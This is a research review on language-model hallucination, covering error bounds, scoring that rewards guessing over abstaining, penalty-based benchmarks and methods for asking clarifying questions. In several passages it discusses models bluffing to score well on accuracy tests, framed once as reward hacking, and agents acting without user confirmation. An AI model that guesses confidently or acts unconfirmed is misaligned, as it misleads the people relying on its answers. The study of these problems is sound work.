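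In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor otherwise known fell from 85% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% for the 27-billion one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts when they answered directly. A fact counted as recalled if the model answered each of four questions about it, two in each direction, correctly more than half the time. Because larger models stored more of the facts, the confabulation rates from the two small models are likely to be too high for the strongest systems, at least on facts from an encyclopedia. Even a larger model would lack a fact that appears nowhere in its training text, such as a particular computer scientist's birthday.

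Rewording a question can be informative about a single error even when it doesn't change overall performance. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in overall performance in 104 statistical tests. But Faghih and colleagues found that answers to individual questions can switch between right and wrong while the average barely moves.

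Rewording can miss knowledge that the model has stored, though. The model in the Oasis example would probably fail every paraphrase of the question about which band first played at the Boardwalk, because each one still starts from the club and asks for the band. The error would then count as a confabulation under the rewording test, even though the fact is stored. Calderon and colleagues found that most models were worse at recalling facts in this reverse direction than in the forward one, but did at least as well in reverse when they could pick the answer from a list.

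Working through intermediate steps also helps. Among models built to reason before they answer, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. The rewording test required answers only, which gave the models little chance to do this. An investigator who gets only wrong answers should therefore let the model reason, and also ask for the fact in the other direction, before trying search or new training. A multiple-choice version is less conclusive, because a model that has not stored the fact will still guess correctly among four options a quarter of the time.

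## Scoring answers so that guessing does not pay

A model that lacks a fact and cannot look it up can still avoid a false answer by abstaining, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist. On their account, pretraining leaves a model with questions it can only guess at, and accuracy tests reward guessing. In this section, a hallucination is a false answer to a question on which the model could have abstained.

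### Where the bound on errors comes from

The background section used a bound from Kalai and colleagues to show why a pretrained model gets a stranger's birthday wrong:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible false ones, and the classifier's test draws half its texts from each. The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and both imply errors in writing:

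- It can accept a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the misclassification rate.
- It can reject a valid text. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up a share q of the training distribution, and so q/2 of the test. The model's total probability for all texts below the threshold can differ from q by at most δ, so it is at least q − δ. Valid texts can take up at most |V|/|E| of this total, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest goes to false texts.

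Adding the two cases together gives the bound. It holds for any model but is informative only if both correction terms are small. The first is small when a question has many plausible wrong answers. The second tends to be small after pretraining. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct the total. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which fit this explanation. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

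Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains many, which should only raise the error rate. They also assume that training prompts resemble those that users send, which they admit is unrealistic. They judge a reply using only the prompt and the reply itself. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones does not count as an error, so the theory is of little use for underspecified questions.

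### What facts seen once can predict

The theorem behind the rule of thumb about birthdays (if 20% are seen only once, at least 20% will be wrong) concerns facts that models have never seen. The rule does not mean that models forget whatever they have seen only once.

Suppose a text states Einstein's birthday eight times and two strangers' birthdays once each. The fraction in the theorem is the number of facts seen once divided by the number of statements, not the number of people, so here it is 2/10. Alan Turing used this fraction to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. In this example, it suggests a roughly 20% chance that the next birthday statement concerns a fourth person, whose birthday a model would have to guess even if it had memorized the other three.

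In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues show that a model that remembered every fact it had seen and guessed evenly on the others would come close to the lower bound. Its error rate would be about the fraction of facts seen only once. Real models also forget, so they may do worse. This rate assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so users who ask about obscure people more often than that will see more errors.

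The full theorem also corrects for the size of the text. With s for the fraction of facts seen once, N for the number of training statements and m for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, it states that with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million statements and 8% for one million. For 10,000 statements, the formula gives a negative number, so no minimum is guaranteed. The familiar "at least 20%" therefore applies only in the limit of a very large text.

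The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, chosen at random, that no other fact helps to predict. It also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way. The training text can include "I don't know", but adding such replies doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does and still gives an answer the rest of the time.

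Kalai and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborates the relationship. However, facts seen only once in training cannot explain every error. Most publications appear in several places, such as reference lists and the author's web page, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Other errors do not come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

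### Why accuracy rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers could train a model to abstain, but accuracy tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. On 3,650 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guessed would score about 10 points more than one that always abstained, but it would also give about 3,640 false dates.

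A request for clarification also scores zero. When asked for an unnamed chief's tribe, a model that replies "Which chief do you mean?" gets no points, while one that guesses "Apache" gets a point if the answer key is based on Geronimo. Training can have the same flaw. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) points out that the standard reward for short answers is zero for both errors and expressed uncertainty.

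Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an abstention would probably score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use scores like these to choose between models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues conclude that another specialized hallucination test will change little as long as the main tests still reward guessing.

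They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When prompted to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore reflected its abstentions rather than a lack of knowledge.

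### Stating the score in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, a test question that includes the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0, where t is between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model should answer only when p is greater than t.

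Taking points off for errors creates the same incentive. Subtract t from all three scores and divide by 1 − t, and a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.) Here is what two models should do:

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, with 0.75 for abstaining | Expected score for answering, with a penalty of 3 | Best choice |
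|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60, less than 0.75 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 90% | 0.90, more than 0.75 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

Under accuracy scoring, both models should answer.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in several national exams. Most language-model tests that penalize errors, however, don't mention the penalty to the model, so it can't adjust its caution to match. A model that scores best under one penalty will then score worse than a more or less cautious model under another. If the question states the penalty, the same model can do well at every setting by abstaining more as the penalty rises. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing accuracy and errors under several stated penalties, without asking the model for a probability.

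However, users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could therefore learn to be careful when it sees a rubric and still bluff in ordinary conversation. The rubric also has no separate score for a hedged answer, and a clarifying question earns t only if the grader treats it as an abstention.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues applied a consistency check to four models to see how scoring affects the appeal of a remedy. Each model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

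The table shows each result without the check and then with it. The share of wrong answers is calculated as the accuracy minus the published score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Correct when told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
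| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most users would welcome that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at all four penalty settings (0, 1, 3 and 9).

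At a penalty of 0, the rubric told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in accuracy come from that step, which a developer could use without an open rubric. At a penalty of 1, the check improved the scores whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that the check is worth adopting when errors are penalized, but it provides less evidence that the prompt has to mention the penalty.

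Stating the penalty in the prompt raised the models' scores even without the consistency check. At a penalty of 1, adding the rubric raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly more than the check achieved without a rubric. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.43 to 0.46. The rubric also takes much less computation, since the check requires two answers and a comparison for every question.

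At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Even when a model is told how sure it must be to answer, it can misjudge how likely its answer is to be right.

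### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues name Xu and colleagues (2024) among those who argue that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which scoring then raises. OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

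The paper supports the reply with an imaginary system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. A model can do the same with hard problems, such as a code it can't break. This is a sound objection to the claim that every possible language model must hallucinate.

But nobody would use the calculator and database as a general assistant. Kalai and colleagues cite two theoretical studies which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid responses. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. A model can avoid errors if there is no limit on how often it may abstain, so the useful question is how many right answers it has to give up to reach a given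 error rate. The negative scores on SimpleQA show that four frontier models could not yet abstain selectively enough to meet a target of one error in ten answers.

OpenAI also argues that a small model may be able to recognize its limits more easily than a larger one. A model that can't answer any questions in Māori can always respond "I don't know", whereas a model that can answer some has to estimate whether each answer is correct.

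### Criticism of the incentive account

Guessing provably maximizes accuracy, but this does not show that accuracy tests cause models to hallucinate. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, though the later version of the paper added the SimpleQA experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a lack of knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs, so a difference in its behavior is easier to attribute to incentives. The paper presents this as a complement to the work of Kalai and colleagues, not a correction.

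*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate training reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers. This shows that training rewards affect guessing, but it doesn't show whether leaderboards determine which rewards developers choose. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so a lower headline score doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a more cautious model.

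*"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI* raises a more basic objection. Abbott argues that models learn to produce fluent language, not to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so there is no reason to expect them to tell the difference. This describes pretraining fairly, and OpenAI also notes in its summary that the training text carries no true or false labels. However, models do pick up some information about which of their answers are right. If they had none, the consistency check would have removed equal proportions of right and wrong answers. Instead, it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the four models and between a seventh and just over a quarter of the right ones. Abbott's point is stronger as a warning that better scoring can't make a model abstain when it has no way of detecting its error.

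### Current scores on a test that penalizes errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and abstentions carry no penalty, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

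At launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from the new version aren't comparable with earlier ones. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed these leaders:

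| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct:

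hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. On the rest of those questions, it abstained or was partly right.

The definition can rank models in the opposite order to the one a user would expect. A model with 90 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 50%. One with 20 right, 5 wrong and 75 abstentions has a rate of 6%, although 20% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about 5% for the first model. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the list, at 1%.

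If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the published figures give a fuller comparison of two leaders:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Selective risk | about 7% | about 24% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, but when Carbon answers, it is much more likely to be right. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Argon must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, since its net score wasn't among the top three.

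Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its main ranking of models, so errors now count on at least one prominent leaderboard. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* gives the weights in version 5.0 as 10% for accuracy on these questions and 5% for avoiding hallucinations by the definition above. If Fable 5.1 replaced one abstention in a hundred questions with a right answer, its hallucination rate by that definition would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which would roughly cancel the gain in accuracy in the ranking. The rate would not rise if it counted wrong answers as a share of all questions.

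With the net score's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is too lenient for questions about drug doses. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, though Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

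## Asking the user a clarifying question

A model that abstains avoids giving a false answer, but the user still doesn't get a right one. If the question is underspecified, the model can do better by asking for the missing detail, though *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely ask, even about questions they can recognize as ambiguous. In this section, a model hallucinates when it answers a reading of the question that the user did not mean, without warning the user that it chose that reading.

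### When asking is worth an extra turn

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that handles this well goes through four steps:

1. It notices that the question has readings with different answers.
2. It estimates how likely the user is to mean each one.
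3. It finds a question that separates them. "Which film do you mean?" does this, while "Can you tell me more?" may not.
4. It uses the reply to answer the original question.

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask this mean the 1967 film and 40% the 2016 film, and that the model is right 90% of the time once it knows which. If it guesses the likelier film, it succeeds 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. If it asks, it succeeds 90% of the time. The gain is 0.36, so if a right answer is worth one point, the model should ask whenever the extra turn costs the user less than 0.36 points. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a general rule:

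net value of a question = expected value of acting after the reply − expected value of acting now − cost of asking

The model asks the question with the highest net value, or answers at once if no question has a net value above zero.

Low confidence alone is a poor reason to ask a clarifying question. Suppose a user asks a clear question about an obscure fact, and the model has only a 10% chance of answering correctly. The model is much less reliable here than on the Jungle Book question, but asking would waste a turn without improving its chances, because the user has nothing to add.

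The gain also shrinks when one reading dominates. If 95% of users mean the 1967 film, asking adds only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. When errors do harm, the gain grows. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing in the original example scores 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 and asking scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the gain doubles to 0.72. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in much the same way, asking when their best available action could turn out far worse than what they would do with full information.

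The calculation so far assumes that the user's reply is always right. *CAPTURE* (2026) models the case where asking carries a fixed penalty and the reply is sometimes wrong. If 10% of replies name the wrong film, asking succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the gain falls from 0.36 to 0.27. If 40% of replies are wrong, following them is no better than guessing.

### Stating an assumption or answering every reading

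Instead of asking, the model could reply, "In the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway voiced the snake." A user who meant the other film can see that the answer is about the wrong one and write back. If all of these users do, 90% of users end up with the right answer, the same as with asking, but only 40% need a second turn. If only half of them notice, the share of users who get the right answer drops to 0.54 + 0.18 = 72%.

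A stated assumption works well when a mistake does little harm and is easy to spot, but not when an agent is about to delete files or buy a ticket. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure, because the agent has invented a requirement instead of asking about it. This rule seems too strict for a chatbot's answer, which the user reads before acting on it. It makes more sense for code, because a program built on a false assumption can run without a visible error.

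The model could also name both actors, each with their film. This takes one turn and a few more words, so a question is hard to justify when there are only two short answers. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) examined the causes of ambiguity in a sample of factual questions, and in 44% of cases the cause was that the question had several valid answers. One example was when West Germany won the World Cup, where answering "1954, 1974 and 1990" serves the user better than asking "Which time?" Listing is less practical when there are many readings or when each needs a long answer, such as a research report.

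A model can list answers only for the readings it identifies. Tang and colleagues had models list all plausible answers to ambiguous questions, then compared each list with the answers the same model could give when given every reading. They scored the lists using F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls if a list omits right answers or includes wrong ones. Qwen3-30B scored 24.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 46.9. These scores are low partly because the answer key omits valid answers. On 100 questions with a corrected key, GPT-5.5 scored 68.5. Listing is therefore a reasonable default for strong models, although they still miss readings.

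### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Much of this research uses AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of real Google queries that marks which are ambiguous and gives an answer for each reading. Its annotators found about 56% of the queries ambiguous. CLAM, a 2022 method, has a model classify a question as clear or ambiguous and prompts it to ask for clarification only if the question is ambiguous. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) points out that CLAM relies on a few worked examples in the prompt, so nothing in it optimizes the decision to ask.

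An ambiguous question is not worth clarifying if the model knows none of the answers. Zhang and Choi therefore ranked questions by how much a user's reply would improve the model's answer. Clarification helps most when the user's intent is unclear but the model knows the facts. To find such questions, their method INTENT-SIM simulates several conversations in which users reply to a clarifying question, and measures how much the simulated users' intentions vary. When models could ask about only 10% of inputs, choosing those inputs with INTENT-SIM improved performance twice as much as choosing them at random. INTENT-SIM outperformed the other methods they tested in four of six combinations of model and task.

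They also measured accuracy when models received a clarification for every input. GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA rose from 51.8% to 61.8% when readings were weighted by how common they were in the original data, and from 22.7% to 40.8% when all readings were weighted equally. The first gain is smaller because users often mean the reading that the model would have guessed. Both gains are probably too high, because a model that had seen all the readings wrote the questions and the replies.

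A clarifying question helps only if the model can use the reply. When GPT-3 translated ambiguous English sentences into French, clarification raised its accuracy from 50% to 85.8%, but four Llama 2 models dropped to between 40.9% and 46.6%. The Llama 2 models did no better when they received the context directly, so badly worded questions were not the main problem.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by testing how much of it clarification removes. The method writes several clarified versions of a question, has the model answer each one, and splits the entropy of the answers:

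total uncertainty = uncertainty due to ambiguity + average uncertainty after clarification

Suppose the model names Holloway half the time and Johansson half the time, for a total entropy of 0.69. If it always gives the same actor once the question names a film, the entropy falls to zero, so all of it was due to ambiguity. If the question asks for a stranger's birthday, clarifying it leaves the dates as scattered as before, so nearly all the uncertainty is due to ignorance. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to distinguish ambiguity from ignorance using only the pattern of the answers, without rewriting the question.

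Tang and colleagues argue that a model should decide whether to ask based on how many valid answers it knows. If it knows none, it should abstain; if one, it should answer; and if several, it should ask. Their method, CircleClar, has the model list possible answers and write a clarified question for each. The model then answers each clarified question several times, and CircleClar keeps only the listed answers that the model reliably repeats. On AmbigQA, this check almost doubled Qwen3-30B's F1 compared with listing alone, to 46.3, but raised GPT-5.5's only to 49.3.

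Most earlier methods, including INTENT-SIM, scored close to chance at detecting whether the model itself knew several valid answers. The test is slightly unfair, because most of them were built to detect whether the question has several readings, regardless of what the model knows. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) has a model look at a sample of its own answers before choosing an action. In most of the settings Tang and colleagues tried, this worked little better than always taking the same action.

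The rule for a single known answer is risky. A model with information about only the 2016 film would name Scarlett Johansson as the voice of the snake even when the user is asking about the 1967 film, which is the kind of hallucination that clarification should prevent. Naming the film in the answer would solve this and add only a few words. CircleClar also can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

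### CLAIM: learning from disagreement between models

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to ask and what to ask about. Rather than pay people to write examples, they produced about 10,000 of them automatically, in four steps:

1. Five different models answer a query, and a program computes the semantic entropy of their answers. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50. The threshold is 0.45, so one dissenting model is enough to mark the query as unclear.
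2. Another model reads the query and judges whether it lacks essential information. If this verdict conflicts with the entropy test, a further model decides.
3. For each unclear query, a model writes three questions about different missing details, along with a simulated reply to each.
4. The five models answer the query again with each reply added. The program keeps the question that reduces the entropy most.

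Suppose three models name Holloway and two name Johansson, which gives an entropy of 0.67. If the user answers the question "Which film?" with "The 1967 one" and all five models then name Holloway, the entropy falls to zero, so the gain from asking is 0.67. Asking whether the user wants the full cast list would leave the models split three to two, so the gain would be zero.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these examples and then used reinforcement learning to reward outputs that matched the decisions in them. Building an example takes up to 25 calls to other models, but the trained model needs only one pass per query.

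Disagreement between models isn't enough to tell whether a question is ambiguous or the models don't know the answer. Five models asked for a stranger's birthday may well give five different dates, an entropy of 1.61, although the question is clear. The second step should catch such cases. Its result conflicted with the entropy test in 52% of the training examples, so the quality of the training data depends heavily on the model that settles these conflicts.

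Yang and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks: ClariLM-test (synthetic queries), IN3 (vague instructions for agents) and CLAMBER (general questions). The table shows how often each method was right about whether to ask. Its first row is the share of queries that need clarification. ClariLM is an earlier method trained on about 120,000 examples.

| | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
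| Always asking | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| ClariLM | 81.3% | 89.7% | 64.2% |
| CLAIM | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

Training clearly improved the Llama model. But CLAIM leads ClariLM by one point or less on two benchmarks and trails it on IN3, where a program that always asked would also beat it. Its advantage is that it needed about a twelfth as many examples. (One published figure must be an error. The untrained pipeline has an accuracy of 71.95% and an F1 of 91.58 on ClariLM-test, but with that accuracy, F1 can't exceed about 82.)

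Before reinforcement learning, choosing the question by its effect on entropy raised the share of questions about the expected missing detail from 43% to 55% on ClariLM-test. The finished model still asks about that detail 57% to 64% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Some of its other questions may be useful, because a vague request often lacks several details.

These tests all end before the user gets an answer. They show that CLAIM makes better decisions about asking than the untrained model, but not how many wrong answers this prevents.

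### Rewarding questions for what happens later

Ordinary preference training may discourage clarifying questions. People comparing two replies may prefer a complete answer, even one based on a guess, to a question that hasn't produced an answer yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore score each reply by the outcome of the conversation. They simulate one user for each accepted answer. Each user replies to the clarifying question, the model then answers, and the score is the share of users who get the answer they expected.

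Answering the Jungle Book question with "Holloway" satisfies one of two users and scores 0.5. Asking "Which film?" scores 1 if the model then answers both users correctly. Asking "Do you mean the python, Kaa?" scores at most 0.5 because both users give the same reply. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. Training then makes the model more likely to give the preferred reply in each pair.

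They tested this on 1,960 AmbigQA questions with three small base models. The results for Llama 2 7B, in F1, were as follows:

| Method | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All | Asks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.1 | 0% |
| Several sampled answers | 25.0 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 0% |
| Always asks, ordinary preference scores | 31.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 | 100% |
| Always asks, scores from later turns | 38.3 | 28.2 | 32.8 | 100% |
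| Chooses whether to ask | 28.9 | 21.1 | 24.3 | 56% |

Scoring by later turns beat ordinary preference scores by 4.5 points overall. Asking a clarifying question improved on a single direct answer by 12.9 points for clear questions, more than the 11.4 points for ambiguous ones. This is odd, because a user who asks a clear question should have nothing to add. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking for clarification can help even when the original question is clear.

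A more likely explanation is that the simulated users gave hints. GPT-4 played the user and saw the expected answer when it wrote each reply. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have contained hints. The training may also have taught the models to ask for hints, because the simulated users in training knew the answers too. For all three base models, the advantage over ordinary preference scores was larger on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Some questions marked as clear may have readings that the annotators missed, but the gains are still not a sound estimate of what real users would get.

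The model that made its own decisions had learned little about when to ask a clarifying question. It scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers kept its rate of asking the same but chose at random when it asked.

*CollabLLM* (2025) applies the same idea to longer conversations. It simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, and rewards the reply according to how well the simulated conversation goes.

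The study by Pranav M R and colleagues is easier to interpret because the researchers knew exactly which details were missing. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by asking a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description. With one question allowed per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of them and the original model 28%. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered 14% and the original 15%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

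Deciding when to stop asking was again harder. When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they usually asked too few, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than with a fixed number. Training with a simulated user who might stop replying at any moment didn't help. Even when tested with such users, that model recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the one trained with patient users.

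A model may not need training to decide when to ask a question if it can estimate the question's value first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents REVOIR, which does this with a few examples in the prompt. On ADAPT, a test of how well an assistant meets a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them, while a model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored around six points higher than a version that always asked. Asking more questions therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, and it takes more of the user's time.

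### Poor questions and unhelpful replies

A clarifying question can fail because it doesn't identify the missing information. In *ClarEval*, some agents noticed a problem with an instruction but asked only "Can you provide more details?", and the simulated user had nothing specific to reply to. A real user might guess what the agent wanted to know, but would get no help from the question.

A precise question can also fail if the user doesn't know the answer, for example because the answer is an unfamiliar technical term. The model could describe the options in plain words and let the user pick one. If a quarter of users can't say which reading they mean and the model has to guess, the gain in the Jungle Book example falls from 0.36 to 0.27.

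Most simulated users know what they want and answer any relevant question accurately, so a model trained with them learns little about confused or careless replies. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who describe their needs less completely. These agents sometimes acted without confirmation, and the paper warns that this could harm such users in practice.

*MIMESIS* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by training them on real conversations and on people's own accounts of why they sent each message. These accounts should help because ordinary chat logs record what users wrote but not what they had misunderstood.

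### Studies with real users

Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their model with 76 people. Each person saw a photograph and wrote a prompt for an image generator to reproduce it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, and the person could stop at any time. Everyone used both the original and the trained model.

| Average per picture | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
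| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model got better pictures from fewer questions, which is good evidence that skills learned with simulated users can carry over to people. However, the improvement is small on a scale where identical pictures score 1, and people had to read and write more in total. They could also answer almost any question by looking at the photograph, while someone who asks for help with a decision has no such reference.

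Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied what people do with the answer that follows a clarifying question. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with fixed requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then received three prepared answers, two of which broke one requirement. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but a faulty answer proposed a two-week delivery.

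| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant but checked its work less. They accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the mistake concerned a part of the task that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another part, which is close to the 39% accepted by people who had received no questions. A question about who would install the lock, for instance, may have given people the impression that the assistant had handled everything about the installation, including the deadline.

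People who were asked questions got answers that followed their preferences, while the others got options chosen at random. Some of the extra acceptance may therefore have come from answers that suited people better rather than from the questions themselves, though this can't explain why the location of the mistake mattered.

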